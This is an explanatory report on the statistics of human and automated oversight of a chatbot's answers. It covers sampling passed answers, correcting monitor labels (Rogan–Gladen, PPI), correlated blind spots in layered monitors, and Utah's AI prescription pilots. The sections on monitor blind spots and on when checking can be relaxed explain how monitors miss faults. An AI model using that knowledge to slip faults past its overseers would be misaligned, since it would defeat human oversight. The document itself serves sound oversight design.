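If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9% of faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss about 15%, according to the formula for shared errors between models. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, because deference to a colleague may otherwise replace automation bias.

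Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading, in which two people read each image, inconclusive because one study found that it reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found that it did not. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with double reading.

Giving all 135 escalated answers a second review would use 135 of the 365 spare reviews staff have each day. Reviewing a random sample twice would halve the number of different answers they could check. If one vote is enough to reject an answer, adding a second reviewer also makes it more likely that a sound answer will be rejected, so staff may need a third person to settle disagreements.

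### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the monitor's decision. The evidence for this is indirect, because Schroeder and colleagues did not test showing AI suggestions after people had answered. They did show that seeing suggestions changes people's labels, and that the way suggestions are presented affects the result. All five workers agreed in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when the interface had already highlighted the AI's choices.

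Permanently hiding the monitor's verdict would also deprive reviewers of useful information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. Explanations from the AI do not reliably prevent this and can increase trust in wrong answers. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the verdict after the reviewer has answered and record any change of mind.

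Another approach is to show reviewers how much to trust each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded traffic-light rating for each case, based on the verdicts of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

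This is direct evidence from a randomised trial, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves. If the three other models also make the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, the light could be green for a wrong answer and make the doctor more confident in it.

### Limits on workload

The result at the hospital that cut its alerts by 75% gives some support for limiting how many flags each reviewer sees. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* also cites research in which doctors paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rose. Neither result shows how many AI answers reviewers can read before their accuracy drops.

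Giving reviewers more time per case may not be enough. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and that video-recording them improved detection overall without reducing the effect. Letting people correct a recent answer did help in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, and the invented service could easily let reviewers reopen a case. Managers could also compare how many planted faults reviewers catch early and late in a shift, and set the daily limit where performance starts to fall.

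## How can a few human checks show what a monitor misses?

Staff who read only the answers a monitor flags can measure its precision, the share of its flags that are right, but not how many faults it missed. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, tested a large language model on 898 conversations between software developers, 202 of which people had labelled toxic. All 101 of the model's flags were right, but it missed the other 101 toxic conversations.

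The missed cases may also differ from the ones a monitor catches. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The labels passed a precision check, but the remote jobs the model missed differed in pay by about 6% from those it found.

### Reading a sample of passed answers

At its medium threshold, the invented service's single monitor flags 1,089 answers a day, 90 of them faults. It passes the other 98,911, which contain ten faults. If staff spend a whole day's budget checking 500 randomly chosen passed answers, there is a 95% chance that they find no faults. If they find none, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of passed answers could still be faulty, or about 590 a day.

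This gives a range for the monitor's sensitivity. If it catches 90 faults and misses 590, its sensitivity is 90 ÷ 680, or 13%. If it misses none, its sensitivity is 100%. One clean day of checks can't rule out anything in between. (Staff would also have to review some flags to learn that about 90 are right.)

Pooling several days of checks narrows the range considerably, as long as neither the service nor the monitor changes in the meantime.

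| Passed answers reviewed | Chance of finding no faults | If staff find none, missed faults a day could be as high as | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one day) | 95% | 590 | 13% |
| 3,500 (one week) | 70% | 85 | 52% |
| 15,000 (30 days) | 22% | 20 | 82% |

After 30 days, staff will probably have found one or two missed faults. If they find two, the upper limit on missed faults is about 42 a day, and the monitor's sensitivity is at least 68%.

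In a check of this kind, Rahman and colleagues report that four of 4,800 conversations their system had labelled non-toxic were in fact toxic. That is 0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. If those conversations were typical, the interval corresponds to between 23 and 213 toxic conversations in every 100,000 that the system passed.

Staff can learn more from the same number of reviews by reviewing more of the answers that scored just below the threshold. If the service lowered its threshold from medium to low, the monitor would flag another 4,003 answers a day, including seven of the ten that contain missed faults. If staff review 120 of these answers every day, along with 380 of the other 94,908 passed answers, they will find six or seven missed faults a month instead of one or two. Once they weight each fault to account for its chance of selection, the typical error in their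 estimate of missed faults falls from about eight a day to about six.

Most of the remaining error comes from answers that the monitor scored as clearly safe. Staff would review 11,400 of those in a month and probably find no faults, but up to 25 faults a day could still go undetected. If staff stopped reviewing these answers to concentrate on near misses, they would never see the faults that the monitor scored as clearly safe.

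*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two ideas by dividing outputs into groups and favouring risky outputs within each group. On a private dataset where a classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as precisely as 3,200 random labels would have. When risky outputs were favoured without grouping, 500 labels were about as precise as 2,100 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, however, favouring risky cases without grouping did slightly worse than random choice, because the risk score predicted the classifier's mistakes poorly.

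### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another approach starts from the number of flags and corrects it for the monitor's known errors. The flag rate is made up of true flags and false ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × fault rate + false-positive rate × (1 − fault rate)

Solving this for the fault rate gives:

fault rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human checks alone.

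At the invented service, the flag rate is 1.089%, sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%:

(1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

The answer is exactly right only because the inputs are. If staff put the false-positive rate at 1.05%, the formula returns about 0.04%, less than half the true rate. At 1.1%, it returns a negative number. The formula subtracts the expected false flags from the total to find the true ones. Since there are 999 false flags and only 90 true ones, a slight overestimate of the false flags can cancel out all the true ones.

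To estimate the fault rate to within half its value this way, staff would have to measure the monitor's false-positive rate on about 190,000 sound answers. They could get the same precision without the monitor by counting the faults in about 15,000 randomly chosen answers. Dobi and colleagues similarly point out, for rare violations on Pinterest, that when 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong.

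Corrections have failed in practice because there were too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether films and products that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, it estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The correction also fails when a monitor flags nothing, as happened with the automated check on the coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied. When the flag rate is zero, the formula can't give a fault rate above zero, whatever the check's sensitivity.

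Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, before trusting a corrected figure. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. The invented monitor has a high J of 0.89, but its corrected estimate is still fragile because faults are so rare. A service like this one should also compare the false-positive rate with the fault rate it wants to measure.

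Staff do not need the false-positive rate if they read a random sample of flags. If 8.3% of the flags are right, the monitor catches about 90 faults a day, and dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives a daily total of 100. This estimate depends on the sensitivity. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) points out that how precisely sensitivity can be estimated depends on how many true cases people have labelled, and that random sampling finds few when violations are rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points takes about 35 known faults, which random sampling would take 70 days to find at the invented service.

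### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also corrects a monitor's labels, but without a separate estimate of its sensitivity or false-positive rate. It treats each label as 1 for a fault and 0 for a sound output. People label a random sample, and a program compares their labels with the monitor's:

estimated fault rate = monitor's average label on all outputs − average of (monitor's label − human label) in the sample

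The second term is the monitor's average error in the sample. Because the sample is random, this differs from the monitor's average error on all outputs only by chance. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the rate people would have found if they had labelled everything. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size, however inaccurate the monitor is.

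Suppose the invented service uses the two-stage cascade described earlier, which flags 135 answers a day, or 0.135%. Staff review 15,000 random answers in a month and, by bad luck, find only ten faults instead of the expected 15. From these reviews alone they would estimate 67 faults a day. But the cascade flagged only 14 of the sampled answers, when about 20 would be typical. Its average error in the sample is (14 − 10) ÷ 15,000, or 0.027%. The PPI estimate is therefore:

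0.135% − 0.027% = 0.108%

The corrected estimate is 108 faults a day, much closer to the true 100. The correction worked because the sample had fewer flags than expected, which showed that it contained unusually few risky answers.

With a poor monitor, PPI can do more harm than good. The single monitor raises ten times as many false flags as there are faults, and the number that land in the sample varies a lot by chance. A later version, PPI++, deals with this by giving the monitor a weight, λ (lambda):

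estimated fault rate = average human label in the sample + λ × (monitor's average on all outputs − monitor's average in the sample)

The estimate ignores the monitor when λ is 0 and is essentially ordinary PPI when λ is 1. At the invented service, the best λ would be about 0.08 for the single monitor and 0.63 for the cascade, close to the precision of each.

Each figure in the table is the typical error in the estimated number of faults a day when the true number is 100. The figures come from applying Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to a month of 15,000 random reviews.

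| Method | With the single monitor | With the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Count the faults in the sample, ignoring the monitor | 26 | 26 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 92 | 24 |
| PPI | 82 | 21 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 25 | 18 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Here, though, the monitor's quality matters more than the choice between the two. With the single monitor, both are much worse than simply counting faults, and even PPI++ hardly helps. The PPI++ figures are also slightly optimistic, because staff would have to estimate the best weight from a sample with only about 15 faults.

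### How many reviews a monitor can save

How much PPI++ helps depends on the squared correlation between the monitor's labels and people's labels, written ρ². It is 1 if the monitor's labels predict people's perfectly and 0 if they don't help at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula for the effective number of human labels:

effective labels = human labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all outputs))

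Suppose people label 50 of 1,000 outputs and ρ² is 0.4. The effective sample size is then 50 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.95), or about 81 labels. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 multiplied the effective sample size by about 1.5, and a ρ² of 0.6 multiplied it by about 2.3. When ρ² was below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify using the judge.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) expresses the same relationship as the share of human labels saved. With plenty of automatic scores, that share is roughly ρ², so a ρ² of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human labels. Even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save labels if it disagrees consistently, because its scores can be given a negative weight.

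The single monitor at the invented service agrees with careful reviewers on 99% of answers, but nearly all of those answers are sound, and its ρ² is only 0.07. The cascade has a ρ² of 0.54, so 15,000 reviews combined with its labels give an estimate about as precise as 32,000 reviews alone.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings an organisation needs to reach the precision it wants. In one example, a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings, and ρ² is 0.7. If an LLM judge rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65 of them. More judge ratings would reduce that number only slightly, because it can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60.

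The same limit applies to the invented service. Estimating its fault rate to within a tenth of its true value takes about 384,000 random reviews without a monitor. With the cascade, PPI++ could cut this to about 177,000, which is still almost a year of the review budget.

These plans require a value of ρ² before the study begins, usually from a pilot. If the pilot makes the judge look better than it is, the study will have too few human ratings. Kim also finds that people should rate more of the items on which the judge is a poor guide. Dividing the work this way saves up to 12.9% of human ratings if ρ² is 0.8 for one group and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% if the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

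A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correcting. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which many researchers would call almost perfect. Tests on its uncorrected scores found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The judge's few errors favoured one system, so collecting more of its scores would only have made the false difference look more certain.

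Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system that researchers compare. That number suits tests where both outcomes are common. At the invented service, a random sample of 30 answers would contain no faults 97% of the time. If the monitor also flagged none of those answers, its results would match the human labels perfectly, and the software Arawjo describes would treat the monitor as flawless.

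### Choosing which answers people check

PPI uses a monitor's labels to improve an estimate, but people still label a random sample. Active inference also uses the monitor to decide which outputs people label. In the version that Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, attribute to Zrnic and Candès, a program does the following for each output:

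1. It predicts the human label.
2. It estimates how far wrong that prediction could be, and sets a higher chance of human review for less certain predictions.
3. It uses that chance to decide at random whether to ask a person.
4. If a person labels the output, the program adds the prediction's error, divided by the chance of review, to the prediction. Otherwise it uses the prediction alone.

The average of these values is an unbiased estimate, for the same reason that inverse-probability weighting works in a targeted audit.

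In a simple version, staff at the invented service would review 100 random flags from the single monitor and 400 random answers that it passed each day. After weighting, the typical error in the monthly estimate would be about 11 faults a day, compared with 26 for a plain random sample of the same size. Using the monitor to correct the results of random reviews barely helped, but using it to choose which answers to review makes the estimate much more accurate.

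Most of this gain comes from counting the faults that the monitor catches. The 12,000 passed answers that staff read in a month contain only about 1.2 missed faults on average. Staff can therefore estimate the total number of faults fairly well and still know little about how many the monitor misses.

Active selection helps less when the monitor's uncertainty poorly predicts its errors. Sfyraki and Wang reran Zrnic and Candès's code on a voter survey. Giving every case the same chance of review produced slightly narrower intervals than the original method, which gave uncertainty half the weight. They found a similar pattern in two other real datasets and a simulated one.

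Disagreement between models can be an even worse guide to errors. Rahman and colleagues tried several ways to find conversations that a small language model had mislabelled. Checking those where a second model disagreed would have caught only 5% of the errors, and checking those where the first model reported low confidence would have caught 14%. The best method, a program trained on human labels, used scores for features such as rising tension and subtle criticism. It caught 69% of the errors by sending 9% of conversations to people.

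*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a method called AAELI. It uses past reviews to estimate how unpredictable people's labels are for different kinds of output, and sends people more of the outputs whose labels are harder to predict. Every output has at least a small chance of review.

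AAELI also lets staff watch the results as they come in and stop when the estimate is precise enough. For each possible fault rate, the program keeps a running score, like the one in the sequential test described earlier, that tends to grow if that rate is wrong. The program's interval contains the rates whose scores are below 20, so the chance that it ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%, however often staff look.

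In simulations, AAELI needed an average of 620 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, while four other methods needed between 734 and 1,121. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers, it needed about 870, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. Only part of the saving came from how it chose cases, which in one comparison saved 10.4% of labels relative to giving every case the same chance of being chosen. Choosing cases by the judges' own uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing by their disagreement did markedly worse.

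An interval ten percentage points wide is useful for comparing chatbots, but it is 100 times the invented service's fault rate. The savings on these tasks may not carry over to rare faults. The guarantee also assumes that the traffic does not change while staff collect labels.

### Errors in the human checks

All these methods treat people's labels as correct, and small labeling errors matter most when people check passed answers. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one sound answer in 1,000 as faulty. Among the 12,000 passed answers they read in a month, they would record 12 false faults and about one real one. Staff would then estimate that the monitor misses 109 faults a day instead of ten, and that its sensitivity is 45% instead of 90%. A second reviewer could prevent most of this error by checking every apparent missed fault, which adds only about 13 reviews a month.

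Reviewers also overlook faults. When two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one reported defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both reported. In seven of the eight conversations where they differed, one of them had missed a real defect. Planted cases can help staff estimate how often this happens. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found in a field experiment that people missed fewer rare cases when their feedback included a balanced mix of cases and they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

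Automation bias can also distort the correction if reviewers see the monitor's verdict before they label an answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports this flaw in its own labelling form. Staff can reduce the risk by mixing flagged and passed answers in one queue and hiding the flags.

Developers can introduce a similar error if they use the same human checks first to improve the monitor and then to correct its results. The monitor will do better on the checked answers than on new ones, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends using separate sets of labels, and warns that even informal changes to a judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes can cause this problem.

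### When a correction expires

A monitor's error rates can change when the model it checks changes. Fiedler measured how well one judge, Gemma 4 31B, could tell right answers from wrong ones on biology questions. Its score on this measure, J, was 0.53 for one small model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them could make the better model look worse, with an interval that made the wrong result look certain.

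At the invented service, an outdated correction could hide a serious problem. In the earlier drift example, the monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, but its daily flags dropped only from 1,089 to 1,044. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimate of about 49 faults a day instead of the true 100. Managers would see the estimated fault rate fall by about half, while the number of missed faults rose from ten to 55 a day.

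PPI would avoid this mistake if staff used only reviews of the new model's answers. They would have to start a new sample after each update, so the estimate would be less precise at first. If they mix in reviews from before the update, the estimate can be wrong without looking any less certain.

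## How should reviews be divided among the mechanisms, and when can checking be relaxed?

The table compares the four mechanisms at the invented service, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. The amounts of computing are in the invented units from the cascade example.

| | Faults caught a day | What the result shows about the overall rate | Delay | Daily cost | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
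| Random sample of 500 answers | 0.5 | An unbiased estimate, between about 0.06% and 0.16% after a month | Hours to a day | 500 reviews | Almost all of them, whatever their kind |
| Targeted audit of 500 medicine answers | 4 | Nothing outside the group | Hours to a day | 500 reviews | All 60 faults on other subjects |
| Monitor that blocks what it flags | 90 | Little, because the number of flags depends on the threshold | Seconds or less | 30 units per answer, and 999 sound answers blocked | Kinds its developers did not design it to detect |
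| Cascade that escalates flagged answers to people | 85 | Little without a check of the answers it passes | Minutes, if staff work around the clock | 2.5 units per answer, and 135 reviews | Those that either stage wrongly clears |

A fault caught is worth less in the first two rows, because the user has usually seen the answer by then.

The mechanisms' catches also can't be added together. The audit of medicine answers finds four faults in 500 reviews when it is the only check. If the cascade has already caught 85% of those faults, an audit of the medicine answers it passed finds about 0.6 faults.

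### Dividing the 500 reviews

Escalated cases come first because 63% of them are faulty, a far higher rate than reviewers find elsewhere. They take 135 of the 500 reviews, leaving 365 for the other mechanisms.

About 15 faults a day get past the cascade. Roughly ten of them are among the 4,955 answers that stage one flags and stage two clears, so those answers are a good subject for a targeted audit. If staff read 200 of these answers a day, they will find 11 or 12 missed faults a month.

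The last 165 reviews each day go to a random sample of the answers the cascade passes, since staff already read every answer it flags. Over 30 days they read 4,950 sampled answers, with a 49% chance of finding no faults. If they find none, then by the rule of three the fault rate among passed answers could still be as high as about 0.06%, or 60 missed faults a day. Reviewers also confirm about 85 faults a day among the flagged answers, so staff could then conclude that the service produces at most about 145 faults a day and that the cascade catches at least 59% of them.

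Other divisions are possible. In this table, "extra faults" are those found beyond the 85 a day that the cascade already sends to reviewers.

| Escalated / targeted / random reviews a day | Extra faults found in 30 days | Missed faults a day still possible if the random sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 135 / 0 / 365 | 2 | 27 |
| 135 / 200 / 165 | 12 | 60 |
| 135 / 365 / 0 | 21 | No limit |
| 289 / 0 / 211, with a looser stage one | 109 | 47 |

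Moving the 365 spare reviews between targeted and random checks changes the number of faults caught each month by fewer than 20, while the cascade finds more than 2,500. The spare reviews are mainly useful for showing what the cascade misses. Staff who want to catch more faults should use the looser stage one, if the service can support the extra computing.

The split of 200 and 165 is a compromise and may not be the best one. It gives staff examples of missed faults to learn from and some protection in case they are looking in the wrong place.

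### When one kind of fault is much worse

Suppose a fault in a medicine answer does 50 times as much harm as a fault in any other answer, and the cascade is equally accurate on every subject. Each day it misses about six faults in medicine answers and nine in other answers. The six medicine faults account for 97% of the harm from missed faults.

The service could then skip stage two for medicine answers and send reviewers all 286 answers that stage one flags each day. Reviewers would catch 38 of the 40 medicine faults instead of 34. This takes 249 more reviews, so staff would have to drop the targeted audit and cut the random sample to 116 a day. After a clean month, there could still be up to 86 missed faults a day, instead of 60. In return, the harm from missed faults would fall by nearly two-thirds. The average time to clear an escalated case would rise from four minutes to 12, by the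 queueing formula used earlier, if staff put these cases ahead of all other reviews.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a general scheme for matching checks to risk. In high- and medium-risk uses, a "human in the loop" confirms or corrects the system's decisions as it makes them. For example, a researcher might check an AI's choice of participants for a clinical trial. In low-risk uses, the system works by itself, and a "human on the loop" supervises it and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, an AI might process reports of non-serious side effects and pass on to a human any that it can't interpret or that may be serious after all.

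The scheme is a sensible starting point, but it assigns a level of oversight to each use of AI, and a general chatbot has thousands of uses. It also doesn't account for the review budget. The invented service gives 5,000 medicine answers a day, ten times as many as its staff can read, so it can put a person in the loop only for a much smaller group, such as the answers a monitor has flagged.

### When the monitor is new

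A new monitor's scores may be a poor guide to its mistakes, so staff have little basis for a targeted audit. In the first month, they could read all the flagged answers and spend the other 365 daily reviews on a random sample of the passed answers. If they found no faults in the month's sample of 10,950, the monitor would be missing at most 27 faulty answers a day, and its sensitivity would be at least 76%.

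This plan assumes that the new monitor will raise about 135 flags a day, but staff can't know the number in advance. If it raises 1,000, they will have to read a random sample. Either way, it is safer to keep the old monitor running and not let the new one block answers until reviewers have measured its precision.

### Why several layers can add little

OpenAI described layered monitoring of its own AI agents in October 2026. Layers are attractive because one check may catch a fault that another misses. If three checks each miss 10% of faults, and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. At that rate, the service would let through one fault every ten days.

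The result is very different if some faults are invisible to every check. Suppose each check still misses ten of the day's 100 faults, but five of those ten are the same for every check, and the misses among the other 95 are independent.

| Number of checks | Faults missed a day if all errors are independent | Faults missed a day if all checks miss the same five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
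| 3 | 0.1 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.001 |

With three checks, the service lets through about 50 faults in ten days instead of one. Each check is just as accurate as before when tested alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

Checks can share a blind spot because the models behind them learned from similar text or, more simply, because they rely on the same reference material or policy. If the monitor and the reviewers use the same outdated dosage table, both will approve the same wrong doses. If the written policy omits a kind of harm, every check that applies the policy will let it through.

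A fourth check of the same sort would therefore waste money, but a less accurate check that uses different information could be worth much more. For example, a program that looks up doses in a current database might miss most kinds of fault, but if it caught half of the five shared faults, it would prevent 25 faults in ten days.

### Switching rules in factories

An organisation that has seen good results for a while will want to check less. Factories have formal rules for this, as part of a method called acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a fixed-size sample from each batch of goods and counts the defective items. The inspector accepts the whole batch if the count is no higher than a set limit, and rejects it otherwise.

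The international standard ISO 2859-1 grew out of a US military standard, MIL-STD-105. Both have three levels of inspection. Compared with normal inspection, tightened inspection makes it harder for a batch to pass, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts when an inspector moves between them under the military standard:

- **Normal to reduced:** after ten accepted batches in a row.
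- **Reduced to normal:** after one batch that the inspector doesn't accept.
- **Normal to tightened:** after two rejections in five consecutive batches.
- **Tightened to normal:** after five accepted batches in a row.
- **Stop inspecting:** if five consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection. In practice, the supplier then has to fix the process before inspection resumes.

The useful feature is the asymmetry. A supplier needs ten good batches to earn reduced inspection and can lose it with one bad batch.

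But copying the numbers would be a mistake. Suppose the invented service treats each day as a batch and accepts it if the 165 random reviews of passed answers find no fault. At the usual 15 missed faults a day, it has a 79% chance of accepting ten days in a row. If the number of missed faults tripled, the chance would still be 49%, because ten days of reviews cover only 1,650 answers. The service would then have about an even chance of relaxing its checks when it should be tightening them.

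Managers would do better to decide how many missed faults a day they want to rule out, then work out how many reviews that takes. To rule out more than 20 a day, staff need about 15,000 reviews that find no faults, which take 91 days at 165 reviews a day or 41 days at 365. A cascade that misses 15 faults a day would have only about an 11% chance of passing this test, so managers might settle for a looser limit or allow a few faults in a larger sample.

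The analogy with factories also fails in ways that a larger sample can't fix. A factory inspector can hold a batch until the result is in and send it back if it fails. Users have already read a day's AI answers by the time staff finish reviewing them, so rejecting them can at most lead to corrections. A factory process can also be fairly stable from one batch to the next, whereas an AI company can change every answer overnight by updating the model, and users can start asking about something new at any time.

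Factory inspection and AI checking also differ in their incentives. In factories, the customer often imposes the inspection. When inspection is tightened, the supplier has more batches rejected and loses money, so it has a reason to improve. When a company checks its own AI system, relaxing the checks saves money immediately, and people outside the company may not notice the faults it then misses. Rules for tightening or relaxing checks are therefore more credible when someone outside the company applies them.

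### Utah's prescription pilots

In October 2026, Utah approved a similar arrangement, a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of physician review. The app serves adults and offers only treatments applied to the skin. It chooses from preapproved options using photographs and the patient's answers, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology 2026).

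For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies on the company's own description, reports that two doctors do this independently. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a weekly review, whereas the company describes a monthly review of a 10% sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

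Two other companies have pilots in Utah with a similar design. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Legion's pilot, described by the Utah Department of Commerce, also handles renewals. The percentages in brackets are the highest fault rates still plausible, at 95% confidence, if no faults were found in any case up to that point.

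| | Doctors approve first | Doctors review every case afterwards | Later checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | 100 patients (3%) | Up to the 500th (0.6%) | 10% a month, or a weekly sample | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events |
| Doctronic | 250 patients (1.2%) | The next 1,000 (0.24%) | 5–10% a month | None in the review plan |
| Legion | 250 requests (1.2%) | The next 1,000 (0.24%) | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |

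If 1% of Nolla's prescriptions were faulty, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no faults in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 500. At the invented service's fault rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be 61%. The pilot can therefore detect a problem that affects one patient in 100, but could easily miss one that affects one in 1,000. That may be enough for mild acne, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a drug that can kill.

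Nolla needs only 95% agreement to move on. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach that threshold in the first 100 cases about 29% of the time. Legion's second test is much stricter than its first. A system that truly agreed with doctors 98% of the time would pass the first 250 requests 44% of the time, but would have less than a 1% chance of passing the next 1,000.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. A doctor may prefer a different cream when either would do, or may approve a bad choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Nolla's other condition, that no patient has a serious adverse event, probably adds little, because acne creams rarely cause one even when they are the wrong treatment. It is better to rate how much harm each disagreement could do, as Doctronic does. About three months into its pilot, Doctronic had reported nothing worse than "minor-to-moderate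 risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The later percentage samples have a different weakness: a small service produces a small sample. Between January and September 2026, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 renewal requests, according to state data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). At that pace, 5–10% of the completed renewals would be at most about seven a month. Even if doctors found no faults in a year of these samples, the true fault rate could still be nearly 4%. The strength of the check depends on how many cases doctors read, so a small service should set a minimum number instead of a percentage.

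In Utah's pilots, the state controls when a company can move to the next stage. Nolla needs the state's written approval to enter each new stage, and its first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks. Doctronic must likewise show consistent safety in each phase before the next one begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), so reaching the 250th patient is not enough to advance.

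### What should restart the count

Five hundred clean cases are much weaker evidence about a new model than about the one that handled them. Under Doctronic's proposal, clinical outcomes will feed into the AI's training and its safety settings will be updated regularly, but the three-phase review plan has no rule for restarting the count after a change. In Nolla's case, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes the safety protocol. A company could conceivably update a model without changing the protocol, so listing model updates as a trigger would be clearer.

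Restarting at the first stage after every small update would be too strict. Nolla's first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so a company that updated its model every month would never reach the third. One compromise is to run the new version on stored cases that doctors have already judged. If it gives the same prescription in 480 of 500 cases, doctors need to read only the 20 that differ. But stored cases are weak evidence of how the model will handle new kinds of patient, so doctors should also approve some live prescriptions, perhaps the first 100 after each major update.

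Other events call for a narrower or a wider restart. If a company adds a drug, it can start a separate count for that drug and leave the rest alone. Nonalgorithmic describes a similar rule in Doctronic's pilot, where doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. A new group of patients, such as teenagers, should also get a separate count. A serious injury should put the whole service back under prior approval until someone finds the cause, even if the fault rate still looks low.

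The invented service can't have people approve 100,000 answers a day, so its restart has to be more modest. For a month after a model update, staff could suspend the targeted audit and go back to randomly reviewing 365 passed answers a day, as they would for a new monitor.
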